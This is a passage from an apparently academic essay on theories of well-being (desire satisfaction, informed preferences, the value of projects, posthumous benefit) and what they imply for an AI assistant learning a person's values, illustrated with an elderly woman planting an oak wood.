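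A case is harder for the theory when all the gains and losses fall on the same evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She stays all evening, so in Overvold's broad sense of "want", she must want to be there more than she wants to be dancing. A critic concludes that she gets more of what she wants at the soup kitchen and so sacrifices nothing.

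Heathwood calls this inference a fallacy. How good the disco would have been for Alice depends on the desires she would have had there, such as for a particular song or partner, not on how she feels, while serving soup, about dancing. If the critic stipulates that she would have spent the whole time at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is no longer obvious that she gave anything up.

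This defence succeeds against Overvold's argument, but it weakens the case for learning well-being from choices. A choice shows what someone prefers when she makes it, whereas on Heathwood's theory her well-being depends on what she will want later and what she would have wanted had she chosen differently. The planter's decision to dig shows that, while in the field, she preferred digging to sitting by the fire, but not how content she would have been once she sat down.

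### Wanting and being attracted

By 2019 Heathwood had found a case that adding up desires doesn't solve. Two friends both long for the last slice of pizza. One says he couldn't eat another thing and lets the other have it. He craves the slice all evening but never wishes he had taken it. He has acted slightly against his own interest, yet he did what he most wanted to do and didn't change his mind. No later desires go unsatisfied because of his choice.

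Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of "want". In the *behavioural* sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. She wants to do everything she does voluntarily in this sense, and she wants one thing more than another if she would choose it over the other. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, she wants what she finds appealing, is enthusiastic about or views with pleasure. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a country walk, receiving a note from a depressed acquaintance, and going to visit him with a sinking heart. Gosling wants to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but the walk is all he wants in the genuine-attraction sense.

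On Heathwood's view, only desires that involve attraction bear on well-being. The friend who gave away the pizza satisfied a behavioural desire and frustrated a genuine one. A smoker who resists his cravings for a month satisfies his strongest behavioural desire at every moment, but he has a bad month. In a case Heathwood adapts from Fred Feldman, a woman called Lois overhears someone at a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she agrees. She would pay more to avoid this than for almost anything else she wants that day. She does avoid it, but her day is no better for it. Measuring her well-being by her willingness to pay would record an enormous benefit.

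Caring about an ideal can still be good for someone. Heathwood rejects theories that exclude all moral or unselfish desires, because people can be warmly attracted to a cause or to another person's happiness. If the planter delights in the thought of a wood, getting one may satisfy a desire that counts toward her well-being. If she plants only because she promised her father, and the thought of a wood doesn't appeal to her, getting one doesn't make her better off on this view.

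Some people will find that conclusion hard to accept when the task has filled years of someone's life. Heathwood maintains that winning at chess doesn't benefit a being that coolly pursues victory without caring whether it wins, and he compares such a being to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The comparison is convincing for a being to which nothing matters, but less so for a grim and dutiful planter, who would mind very much if the wood failed. Heathwood could reply that minding so much is itself the kind of attitude that counts.

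His distinction matters for value learning because choices are direct evidence only of behavioural wanting. The reward that the logit rule assigns to planting measures how strongly the planter is disposed to plant. Choices are still some evidence of attraction, since what attracts people usually moves them to act. But people also act from duty and habit, and someone who spends an afternoon digging from duty can look exactly like someone who delights in it. On this view, an assistant that aimed at well-being would have to find out whether the person was attracted to the digging or had some other motive.

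The theories differ on self-sacrifice and on the case of the stranger. Most people would say that someone can knowingly sacrifice her own good, and that the stranger's recovery does not benefit the traveller.

| What is good for a person | Is informed self-sacrifice possible? | Does the stranger's recovery benefit the traveller? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole life she prefers, when informed | No | Yes |
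| The highest balance of satisfied desires over her life | Yes, but not in the pizza case | Yes |
| What she wants that requires her existence (Overvold) | Yes, but not when she most wants to do her duty | No |
| What she wants for her own sake (Barrett) | Yes | No, unless he wants it for his own sake |
| The highest balance of satisfied attractions (Heathwood) | Yes | Yes, without a further restriction |

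Overvold's argument therefore refutes only the theory in the top row. Parfit's example also refutes the theory that adds up all desires, and Heathwood needs a separate answer to the example, which he gives in other work. Barrett's theory handles both cases best, but it relies on a feature of desire that he cannot explain in terms of anything else.

### What better information repairs

Fumagalli thinks economists are justified in relying on informed preferences. He concedes that actual preferences often rest on false beliefs or depend on how someone presents the options, and he regards the appeal to ideal preferences as untenable. A planter who knew everything might be so unlike the real planter that we could learn little from her preferences about what is good for the real one.

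Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden reply that informed preferences are a fiction. They see no reason to believe that each muddled person has a rational one inside, whose preferences an economist could uncover. Fumagalli answers that economists needn't assume this. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, for example, count one option as better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choices vary with circumstances that shouldn't matter, Bernheim and Rangel leave open which option is better, unless she has demonstrably misunderstood her options. Fumagalli adds that economists can often work from the consistent part of someone's choices, and that people who realise their choices are circular tend to revise them.

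This method is cautious, and it would often give the planter's assistant little guidance. The planter plants on Tuesday and rests on Wednesday with the same options open to her, so neither counts as unambiguously better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim allows economists to use people's reports of their own well-being, but mainly to work out what those people would choose if they were properly informed. Someone persuaded by Heathwood would instead use choices to help work out what attracts people.

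A deeper limitation of relying on informed preferences is that correcting people's mistakes doesn't change their motives. If the planter knew exactly how much her back would hurt and how slowly oaks grow, she might still plant them. More generally, Barrett argues that desires can be informed, rational and worthwhile and still have nothing to do with the person's own welfare. Fumagalli counts self-sacrifice among the contested cases, on which defenders of informed preferences can take different positions, and argues that every theory of well-being has such cases. This is a fair defence of the theory for ordinary purchases, but an assistant helping people who give up comfort for a project faces the contested case every day.

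### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that well-being can't be preference satisfaction, because people aren't always self-interested and because false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. On their more modest view, preferences can still be good evidence of well-being, just as a thermometer reading can be evidence of a fever.

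Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out the conditions that Daniel Hausman places on this evidence. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and be aiming at their own good. Someone who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger may meet the first two conditions, but she isn't aiming at her own good, so her choice is no evidence that going hungry is good for her. The planter's choice of tea probably meets all three conditions, but her choice of saplings may not. An assistant that followed Hausman would have to know what she was aiming at before it drew any conclusion about her well-being.

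Checking the conditions requires some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks that platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures just as well, including surveys of life satisfaction and diaries of how people felt, and that Hausman has given no reason to trust choices when these measures disagree with them. Fumagalli argues that platitudes won't settle whether a preference is reliable evidence of well-being where theories of well-being disagree. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) likewise argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough.

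These objections count against giving choices priority over other evidence. They don't affect Hausman's negative claim, which matters most for the planter, that a choice is poor evidence of a person's own good when it isn't aimed at that good. If her choices favour digging and her evening reports favour the fire, an assistant that aimed at her well-being would have a reason to give the reports more weight.

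The assistant may still have reason to keep ordering saplings. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, holds that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. But he is writing about public policy, where officials must weigh many people's interests. An assistant works for one person, who may want its help with things that do her no good. Barrett describes wanting a friend's campaign for a local ordinance to succeed. The friend is campaigning for the sake of poorer neighbours, so on Barrett's theory success wouldn't add to the friend's welfare. Even if Barrett thought the ordinance pointless, he would still want the campaign to succeed for his friend's sake.

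## What makes a project matter to the person who pursues it

Barrett's friend cares about winning his campaign although, on Barrett's theory, winning wouldn't make him better off. Some philosophers think a project like this matters to the person in a way that well-being doesn't capture. Others think success in a project is itself part of what makes a life go well, so winning would make the friend better off.

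### Well-being and agency

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Amartya Sen argued that we can look at people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and that neither can subsume the other. Agency concerns how far someone achieves whatever aims she has, and her own well-being may be only one of them. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) gives the example of someone who fights successfully for a cause at great personal sacrifice, perhaps of her life. This can be a great achievement for her as an agent without a corresponding gain in her well-being.

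Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Suppose the planter wants the wood for the village children. If their delight in the saplings cheers her up enough to outweigh the digging, she is better off on balance. Sen calls this sympathy and counts it as part of her well-being. If planting doesn't benefit her on balance and she does it anyway, he calls it commitment and doesn't count it as part of her well-being. The distinction depends on how things turn out for her, so a planter with purely unselfish motives might still gain.

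Commitments also affect well-being indirectly, because people who fail at what they care about feel disappointed and frustrated. Sen accepts this, but he doubts that we can judge how much a person's well-being is at stake from the strength of their desire, since they weren't pursuing the commitment to avoid disappointment. It is just as unsafe to infer that a project matters little to someone because its failure would do little harm to their well-being. A planter who would get over the loss of a wood to fire within a month may have spent twenty years growing it.

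He also separates valuing something from desiring it. Valuing a thing can explain why someone desires it, but desiring it hardly explains why she values it. People who have been constantly defeated may not let themselves desire what they would value if they weren't afraid of disappointment. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, describes the opposite mismatch, in which a diner may want the waiter to bring the ketchup far more intensely than she ever wants to reach her long-term goals. An assistant that judged a project's importance by how badly its owner seemed to want it at the moment would be wrong about both the defeated person and the diner.

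### Why people pursue their projects

Bernard Williams thought that some projects matter because they give a person a reason to go on living. Many of our wants depend on the assumption that we will be alive. Someone who wants a warm coat for next winter assumes she will be alive to wear it, so the want gives her no reason to stay alive. Williams held that a person's "ground projects" can give them that reason. *First steps in an axiology of goals* (Dorsey, 2011) quotes his description of these as projects that "to a significant degree give a meaning to his life".

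If the wood plays this part for the planter, she might not see much point in her tea or her sleep without it, so it isn't just one more good thing alongside them. We could also understand someone dying for such a project, since it was never a means to a longer or more comfortable life. But few of anyone's aims are ground projects. And someone could still reply that whatever gives a life its point also makes that life better for the person living it.

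In *The Status of Well-Being*, T. M. Scanlon (1996) rejects the common belief that a single idea of well-being serves to guide a person's own decisions, identify what a friend or parent should promote, and determine how to take her interests into account in moral argument. He thinks it plays a surprisingly small part in the person's own decisions. His argument covers ordinary aims such as planting a wood. The planter thinks about soil, deer and how the field will look in a century, and these are her reasons for planting. Pointing out that a successful wood would also raise her well-being wouldn't give her a further reason.

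Scanlon thinks a person's projects can contribute to his well-being. Someone who gives up a cherished ambition in order to help his family may have more joy and less stress, but Scanlon thinks his life may still be worse for him because he loses what he would have accomplished. Scanlon also says that a person's life goes no better just because a distant star is made of the elements he hoped for, but he makes an exception for an astronomer with the same hope whose life's work depends on the answer.

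Scanlon argues that if the wood's success is good for the planter, it is good because she had reason to want a wood. An assistant would therefore have to understand her project before it could work out what was good for her. But it may need to think about her well-being more than she does, because Scanlon says that the idea of well-being matters more to a benefactor than to the person concerned, and an assistant is closer to a benefactor. A good friend, for example, would think about her back if she came in from the field limping and still talking about deer fencing.

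### Views that put projects inside well-being

Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, gives the general form of the opposing view, that achieving a goal can make a person better off beyond any good she gets from the thing achieved or the process of achieving it. Suppose someone founds a company to get rich. The company goes bankrupt, but he then inherits millions from an uncle. He has the money he wanted, but he has achieved nothing. If he would have been better off making the same money himself, the difference is the value of achievement.

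The value people find in their projects isn't a feeling. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives the example of a project to find out how and why a small child disappeared. An investigator who settled on the wrong answer could be as satisfied as one who found the right answer, but only the second would have succeeded.

Philosophers who accept the general view disagree about which goals count and for how much. A case in Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013) illustrates the differences. A woman from the privileged class of an undemocratic country cares about political reform above everything else. She protests at a critical moment, knowing that she will spend years in prison for it. If the reform succeeds, it is a triumph of agency on Sen's view, even though her well-being may have suffered badly.

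Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), ties well-being to success in worthwhile goals, especially comprehensive ones that involve much of a person's life. He distinguishes well-being from self-interest, which he considers narrower and closer to bodily needs. On his view, the dissident has sacrificed her self-interest, but her life may have gone better for her than a safe and idle life would have.

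In a 2004 paper, Simon Keller argued that achieving any goal, worthwhile or not, makes a person better off in one respect, and that the benefit grows with the productive effort she puts in. The reform therefore benefits the dissident in some way. Keller thinks other things are good for people too, so she may still have lost more in prison than she gained from the reform.

Portmore argues that people gain more from achieving a goal the more they have invested in it, and that investment means personal sacrifice rather than effort. He imagines three men who want the same thing equally badly. Abe has good reason to believe that he can get it only by pressing a button on his TV remote once this evening. Bert has good reason to believe that he must hold a button down for an hour a day for a year. Carl is in Bert's position, but his button is stiffer and gives him twice as many minor aches. Portmore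 judges that Bert has more to gain from success than Abe, and Carl more than Bert. All three have the same goal and none needs any skill, so he concludes that the difference lies in how much each has invested. He also argues that redeeming a sacrifice is good for a person in itself.

On this account, each year in prison makes the reform's success count for more in the dissident's life. Because this is a matter of degree, Portmore needn't say that a goal achieved without sacrifice is worth nothing to the person. Portmore also thinks the account explains why it can be rational to honour "sunk costs", meaning costs that can't be recovered. If the planter has already ruined her back for the wood, she has more reason to see it through than a newcomer would. This is plausible for past sacrifices, but an assistant would have to be careful with future ones. If redeeming a sacrifice could benefit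 people more than the sacrifice harmed them, they could make themselves better off by suffering needlessly for causes that were going to succeed anyway.

The remote-control cases are not decisive either. We may think Bert has more to lose than Abe only because we imagine how Bert would feel after a wasted year.

Dorsey asks how a successful project compares with what he calls satisfactions, which are smaller goods such as a delicious meal or a good thriller. He defines a project as something that organises a person's actions and decisions over a long stretch of life, such as being a philosopher or working towards the summit of K2. His example is John Buchan, who was often ill but succeeded as a novelist, historian and politician, and became Governor-General of Canada. Dorsey argues that no quantity of satisfactions could make up for losing the one project that gives a life a shape of its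 own. Once a person has such a project, further ones matter less, and enough satisfactions can outweigh them. So if reform was the dissident's only project, no amount of comfort without it would have left her better off, though enough comfort might have done so if she was already a successful novelist.

This leads Dorsey to overrule some people's preferences to avoid pain. He imagines a sickly Johnny Buchan who could become a successful writer if he had a short, painful treatment, but who prefers not to have it. Dorsey thinks Johnny is mistaken about what is better for him. An assistant that followed Dorsey would sometimes urge people to suffer for their work, although we expect concern for someone's well-being to mean urging them to rest.

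Pleasures seem to add up without limit, so if pleasures and projects shared one numerical scale, enough pleasures would eventually outweigh any project. To keep his ranking, Dorsey gives up the common scale and accepts the awkward consequence that we can say a first project is better than any amount of pleasure, but not how much better. Reward functions put everything on one scale, so a learner could follow Dorsey only if it limited the total value that pleasures could add.

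### Hard cases

John Rawls imagined a man whose chosen pursuit is counting blades of grass. Keller's view implies that he benefits from completing a count, while Raz's implies that he doesn't, because the goal isn't worthwhile. Scanlon counts only success in rational aims as a benefit, and would presumably agree with Raz. Dorsey thinks that which projects qualify depends on the correct theory of well-being, though he suspects that this one doesn't. Portmore's argument works with or without a restriction to rational goals. Without one, a man who had given up his marriage and career to count grass would benefit more from success than a man who counted grass only on Sundays.

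Whether Sen would include a man's project of counting blades of grass among his agency goals depends on what Sen means by agency. In *The Standard of Living*, agency covers whatever a person wishes to achieve, which includes counting grass. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes a 1993 version in which agency goals are those a person has *reasons* to adopt, which might exclude it. To apply this stricter version, an assistant would need a theory of good reasons, and it would have to tell some people that what they live for doesn't qualify. The wider version fits better if the assistant should aim at what matters from the man's own standpoint. Under that version, it can help him count and may ask whether he is sure.

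Suppose a man spends years driving a neighbour out of the village and finally succeeds. On Keller's view, his success makes him better off in one respect, which many people find hard to accept. But the success plainly matters to him, and saying so doesn't commit anyone to helping him. An assistant should refuse to help because of what he is doing to the neighbour, and that reason would hold even if success were certain to be good for him. Treating personal value as separate from well-being makes this case easier, because nobody has to show that wicked people can't benefit from success before refusing to help them.

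People also abandon projects. Suppose the planter loses interest in trees at seventy and takes up the cello, while her oaks continue to thrive. Raibley holds that people benefit from realising the values they *currently* have, so the oaks no longer add to her well-being. Portmore raises the question of someone who has sacrificed a great deal for a goal and is about to reach it but no longer cares, though he sets the question aside. His account gives some support to the view that the planter still benefits, because the thriving oaks would redeem her sacrifices. But a project has personal value from its owner's standpoint, and she no longer cares about the trees. An assistant that kept buying saplings to redeem her sacrifices would be serving values she no longer holds.

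The last kind of case is success that isn't the person's own doing. Suppose deer eat every sapling in the field, but a wood grows anyway from acorns that jays have buried. The planter has her wood, but she hasn't achieved it. Portmore treats Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin the same way. It came from a contaminated culture, so Portmore considers it a windfall despite its enormous effect on the world. Raibley requires that the person help cause the success, but not that she do everything. In his example, a man who merely wishes that loggers would stop clearing the Brazilian rainforest gains nothing when they stop, but a man who raised money for the charities that helped stop them does. Raibley admits that some people will find it odd that even the second man benefits, and replies that the size of the benefit depends on how much the man cares.

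Sen later distinguished two kinds of agency success. Someone who wants famine to end succeeds in one sense when it ends, whoever ended it, and in the other only if she helped end it. Which kind a person wants depends on the project. A climber who wants to reach the summit of K2 has to get there herself, but a parent who wants her child cured doesn't mind who finds the cure.

### How far the dispute is about words

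Sen says that the dissident sacrificed her well-being for a cause, while Raz says that she sacrificed her self-interest and that her well-being may have risen. They could agree on every fact about her life, including what she suffered, what she achieved, and how much it mattered to her. Much of their disagreement about the case is over how widely to apply the word "well-being". Raibley notices something similar in the case of a dissident who cares so much about reform that protesting is the best thing she could do for herself. He first suggests that we can admire her act without calling it a self-sacrifice. But he then suggests that we can call it one, because she loses her health, happiness and friends, even though every alternative would have been worse for her.

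The planter's numbers show when the choice of words makes no difference. On the legacy hypothesis, rest is worth 2 to her, digging 1 and the future oak another 2. Let *c* be the share of the oak's importance that a theory of well-being counts as good for her. Then planting is better for her than resting by

1 + 2*c* − 2 = 2*c* − 1.

If *c* is 1, this matches her own ranking of planting. A theory that gave every project full credit, and valued her comfort as she does, would always match her judgment of whether a project was worth what she gave up for it. An assistant that aimed at her well-being would then do the same as one that helped with her projects on her own terms. If *c* is 0, as it is for a hedonist when the oak brings her no pleasure, planting is a sacrifice. The two assistants act differently when *c* is below one half.

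None of the philosophers who count projects as part of well-being clearly gives every project full credit. Raz and Scanlon give some projects no credit. Keller gives credit to all of them but measures it by effort, and Portmore measures it mainly by sacrifice. The effort or sacrifice a project involves may not match how much it matters to the person. Dorsey may give a first project *more* weight than the person does, as he does with Johnny Buchan. So the two aims still differ when a project has to be weighed against comfort, and an assistant that aims at well-being has to choose a value of *c* that the planter's choices don't supply.

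What counts as well-being also matters to anyone who thinks that nothing else has value. Roger Crisp called accomplishment a "Trojan Horse" for utilitarians, arguing that once they count it as part of well-being, they are on the way to giving up the claim that well-being is the only value. *Achievement, welfare and consequentialism* (2001) replies that his arguments don't show this. The definition would matter in the same way for a machine built to maximise well-being, because the machine would give no weight to anything its designers left out, however much people cared about it.

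The difference between well-being and projects also affects what other people owe someone, whatever terms we use. In a 1975 paper, Scanlon imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although the monument matters more to him than food, his claim on others for help building it isn't necessarily as strong as his claim for help getting enough to eat. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon argues more generally that measures of how well off people are for purposes of justice, such as Rawls's list of income, liberties and other basic goods, cover only what social institutions are responsible for providing. A public service dividing its help among strangers could reasonably give the planter's back priority over her oaks, but her own assistant need not.

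It is also an open question whether the success must be her own doing. Suppose the assistant could hire a contractor with a machine to plant the whole field in a weekend. If what matters to her is that a wood stands there, this serves her project completely and saves her the labor. If the point is achievement, then on Portmore's account or Raibley's she would gain less from the contractor's wood, or nothing, unless she had some part in it. She might also want to have planted the wood herself. In that case, hiring the contractor would defeat her project, even if the field looked exactly as she had hoped.

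## Success that comes after the person's death

Suppose a woman plants a field of oaks at 75 and dies at 85, 50 years before the wood is fully grown. An assistant that aimed at her well-being would have to know whether wood that matures after her death could be good for her. If it aimed instead to help with her projects, it would have to know whether the oaks' growth mattered to her project even if it did her no good.

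Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, suspects that most people would deny that anything can benefit or harm someone who has already died. Yet of the three main families of theory, only the experience theories rule it out. A desire theory can count the grown wood because the planter wanted it, and on an objective-list theory some of the goods and evils on the list can depend on later events. If false beliefs are bad for people, for example, then a man who dies wrongly believing that a certain director will win an Oscar next year has one more bad thing in his life. (Like nearly everyone who writes on the subject, Heathwood assumes that there is no afterlife.)

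### The Epicurean argument

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. He was asking whether death is bad for the person who dies, which is a separate question from whether later events can affect that person. Someone could regret the good years lost to death and still deny that later events affect the dead. But similar reasoning applies to later events and supports two arguments.

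One argument that success after a person's death can't benefit her relies on the premise that nothing is good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience. Someone who plants a wood can enjoy the thought of it fully grown, but if she dies before then, the grown wood itself will never affect her experience. A second argument relies on the premise that nothing can be good for a person at a time when she doesn't exist. If the planter is dead by 2086, then on this view the wood can't be good for her in that year.

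Two examples count against the premise about experience. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. The betrayal seems a misfortune for him, even though he never finds out and never suffers for it. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people judge that they would be better off having the same experiences in the real world. A hedonist can reject both judgments, but anyone who accepts either must give up the premise.

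Neither example affects the premise about existence, because the betrayed man and the person in the tank are both alive. Heathwood notes that this premise rules out only harms that occur when the victim doesn't exist. The *cause* of a harm can still come before the victim exists, as when a company dumps toxic waste near a house and harms a child who is born there two years later.

### Parfit's exile

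Derek Parfit thought that a desire theorist should accept that events after a person's death can be good or bad for that person. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, he imagines that he is an exile who tried to give his children a good start in life and can never learn what became of them. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made as a parent. On the Success Theory, which counts his desires about his own life, this is bad for him even though he never finds out. If their lives went badly only after he died, he would be equally unaware of it, so a theorist who counts such failures while he is alive seems to have no good reason to ignore them once he is dead.

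In an example from Jeff McMahan, a man is on holiday on a remote island when his life's work collapses at home on a Friday. The news would have reached him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. McMahan found it hard to believe that the man's misfortune would have been any different if the collapse had come shortly after his death instead of shortly before.

Both examples are persuasive against someone who objects only that the dead don't know what happens, but less so against someone who thinks that only a living person can receive a benefit, because on that view the man can't benefit from anything after he dies on Sunday. A desire theorist can also avoid Parfit's conclusion by counting fewer desires, as Overvold did when he excluded desires for anything that could happen without the person. Heathwood points out that Overvold did this partly because he thought events after someone's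 death could hardly contribute to her self-interest. People's judgments about the dead therefore help to decide which theory of well-being they accept, so we can't simply settle which theory is true and then apply it to the dead.

Our sense of duty to the dead doesn't settle whether events after death can harm a person, either. Suppose a man asks for cremation and his family buries him instead. Most people would say the family wronged him. Harm is the easiest explanation, but Heathwood notes that the family may also have broken a promise or violated his rights, and either would explain the wrong without any harm.

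### When the benefit would fall

If the grown wood is good for the planter, we should be able to say when it makes her better off. Philosophers have given several answers, each with a drawback.

Dale Dorsey holds that a satisfied desire benefits a person at the time she has the desire. On this view, the planter was better off between 75 and 85, while she wanted the wood, because it was going to grow. This respects the premise about existence, but it seems to require an event in 2086 to change the past. Heathwood thinks this worry is mistaken. Suppose Mia announces that the cigarette she is smoking is her last, and five years later she smokes another. The later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one wasn't her last, but it doesn't change the past. In the same way, the oaks' growth would make it true all along that the planter's wish would be fulfilled.

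A more serious problem is that this answer misdescribes how people's lives went at the time. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) considers someone who dies in the middle of his work. We don't say that he fared worse and worse towards the end just because he kept forming ambitions that would go unfulfilled. Nor would we say that the planter's painful winters were better because the saplings survived the deer after she died.

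Harriet Baber dates the benefit to the time when the desired thing happens, which for the wood is fifty years after the planter's death. This matches the ordinary thought that people don't get what they want until it happens, but it implies that someone can benefit after they have ceased to exist. It also has strange results when the desire comes after the event. In Heathwood's example, Fabienne becomes a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers, learns that they played in the 2018 World Series, and wants them to have won it. They lost, so on Baber's view the defeat was bad for her in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

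Frugé (2022), in *Value after death*, accepts that people can be better or worse off after they die. In one example, Joan, a physicist, becomes too ill to continue her life's work and eventually stops thinking about it. Her student Albert secretly solves half the remaining problems before she dies and the other half soon afterwards. Frugé finds it arbitrary to say that Albert's work stopped benefiting her when she died, or that the later solutions benefited her only before her death. But someone who follows Dorsey can treat both halves alike, by dating all the benefit to the years when Joan wanted the problems solved.

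Frugé also has to explain how there can be well-being without anyone who has it. He once suggested that people continue to exist after death as abstract objects, but it is hard to see how something without a mind could fare well or badly. He now prefers to compare well-being to a work of art. If a composer wrote a rule that turns the temperatures of various cities over the next five hundred years into notes, the piece would go on changing after she died. The comparison makes his view understandable, but well-being, unlike a piece of music, seems always to belong to somebody.

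Duncan Purves proposes that the benefit occurs at the time of the desire and the time of its fulfilment taken together. For the planter, that means her last ten years plus the year in which the wood matures. This avoids choosing between the two times, but part of the combined period still falls after her death. The proposal also leaves unclear how much better off she was in any one of those ten years.

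Some theorists say that a satisfied desire benefits a person only if she still has it when the desired thing happens. To show why, Richard Brandt gives the example of his six-year-old son, who wants to celebrate turning fifty with a roller-coaster ride. If he no longer wants to at fifty, nobody would think he should ride for the sake of the child he once was. The planter will not want anything when the oaks mature, so on this view they can't benefit her. The problem is that a wood could then benefit her if it matured the day before her death but not if it matured the day after.

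A desire theorist who wants to keep posthumous benefit must therefore distinguish the planter from Brandt's son. Perhaps the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, whereas the planter wants the oaks to grow whether or not she is around to want it. But Heathwood imagines the boy insisting, when asked, that he should ride even if he has come to hate the idea. The man of fifty still seems to lose nothing by not riding. Another possible difference is that the boy changed his mind, whereas the planter only died. But if he had lost the desire because of a blow to the head, we could still ignore what he wanted as a boy.

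Heathwood considers another reply, that ignoring an old desire does harm someone, but the harm lies in the past and so no longer matters. People seem to care less about past suffering. Parfit imagined a patient who would rather learn that he had already had ten hours of painful surgery than that he faced one hour tomorrow. But if past harms don't matter, then harms to the planter, which would also lie in the past, give an assistant no reason to protect her wood. Heathwood adds that other people may not be entitled to share the patient's preference for pain that is over, and that this preference may not extend to frustrated desires.

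The last answer is that the planter benefits at no particular time. Nagel suggested something like this about death. It can't be true of every benefit and harm, since a headache is bad for someone while it hurts. And if only posthumous benefits and harms occur at no particular time, the exception looks invented to solve the problem. Heathwood leaves the question open, although he thinks the objection about changing the past fails.

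### A good life and a person who is well off

The puzzle arises because people look for a date at which the planter herself is better off. In *Me and My Life*, Kagan argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with that person's life going well. He had earlier suggested that a person is just a body and a mind, so nothing can make her better off without changing one of them. Her life includes much more, such as her marriage, her work and what other people do behind her back. The man with treacherous friends could therefore be well off even though his life was going badly. Similarly, the grown wood could make the planter's life better without making her better off.

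If Kagan is right, the instruction "aim at her well-being" is ambiguous. An assistant that tried to make her well off would count nothing that happened after her death, while one that tried to make her life go well might. This distinction doesn't prove that events after death are part of a life, though it is easier to believe that a biography can continue past its subject's death than that a person can. It also doesn't explain why a better life should matter for her sake if it leaves her no better off.

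Velleman also separates the value of a life from how well the person is doing at each moment, but he treats both as part of her welfare. He compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and rises, through struggle, to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and declines into a miserable old age. Most people think the rising life is better, even if the good and bad moments in the two lives match exactly. It couldn't be better if a life's value were simply the sum of the value of its moments.

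The way events relate to each other matters as well as their order. Velleman imagines a politician whose fortunes improve after years out of office, either because he wins an election or because he wins the lottery and retires. He could be equally well off from day to day in both cases, but the election rewards his years of effort and the lottery makes them pointless. Later events can change what earlier ones meant, and so what they contribute to the life, without changing how good they were at the time.

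Velleman's view could explain how the oaks' growth benefits the planter without improving any of her winters. On this view, her last ten years contributed to a success if the oaks thrive, but were wasted if a developer clears them. Velleman's examples all end within the person's lifetime, so the explanation must also assume that the story of a life can continue after death, and that this story matters to the person. The philosopher Galen Strawson says that he has little sense of himself as someone who was there in the past and will be there in the future, and that he doesn't see his life as a narrative. A planter like him might still want the oaks to thrive, but not because they would complete the story of her life.

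Velleman mentions, but sets aside, a distinction between everything a person has an interest in and the part of it that concerns her own welfare. He suggests that philosophers who accept it should measure a life both by how far it fulfils her interests in general and by how far it fulfils her self-interest. On the broader measure, the wood could count in full even if Epicurus was right about welfare.

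### If the world ended after our deaths

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives reasons to think that people care about what happens after their deaths, whether or not it benefits them. By "the afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would reply that this doesn't matter because they won't be there. Even if it is the thought of the disaster that distresses them, Scheffler argues, the thought would not do so unless the disaster already mattered to them.

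He then asks which activities people would still think worth pursuing. Cancer research would seem much less worthwhile, because a cure may be decades away and its main value lies in helping many people over a long time. A project with either feature is especially vulnerable, and the planter's wood may well have both. Projects that aim at comfort and pleasure seem least vulnerable.

Scheffler agrees that people unsurprisingly lose interest in a goal they can't achieve, but says this misses what the example reveals, which is that people happily work for goals they expect others to reach after they die. The work doesn't seem pointless to them because of their own deaths, though it would if everyone else were going to die too.

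The asteroid is horrifying partly because it kills people we love, so Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but people sink into apathy, and even sex and food lose their appeal. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. If so, he concludes, the existence of future strangers matters more to us in some respects than our own survival does.

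Scheffler's evidence is a novel and his own predictions about how people would react, so he calls his claim a conjecture. The claim is also about what matters to people rather than what is good for them. A hedonist could accept it and still say that the asteroid would not harm anyone who was already dead.

In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) agrees that we have reason to hope humanity survives us, but thinks Scheffler infers too much from this. Someone who believed that only experiences have value could also be horrified by the end of humanity, because the last generation would suffer grief and fear and miss the good experiences of a longer life. Someone with no wish to pass on her values could want humanity to continue simply because more good lives would make the world better. Cholbi also doubts that valuing something means wanting to preserve it, since we can value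 childhood without wanting to remain children.

These objections do not refute Scheffler's most relevant claim, because Cholbi accepts that people care about more than their own experiences. But they show that an assistant could know the planter cared about the field's future and still misunderstand why. A fenced wood that nobody visited would be a failure if she wanted the oaks for the pleasure of people walking under them, but it might be a complete success if she wanted the field to be a wood, as it was in her grandfather's day.

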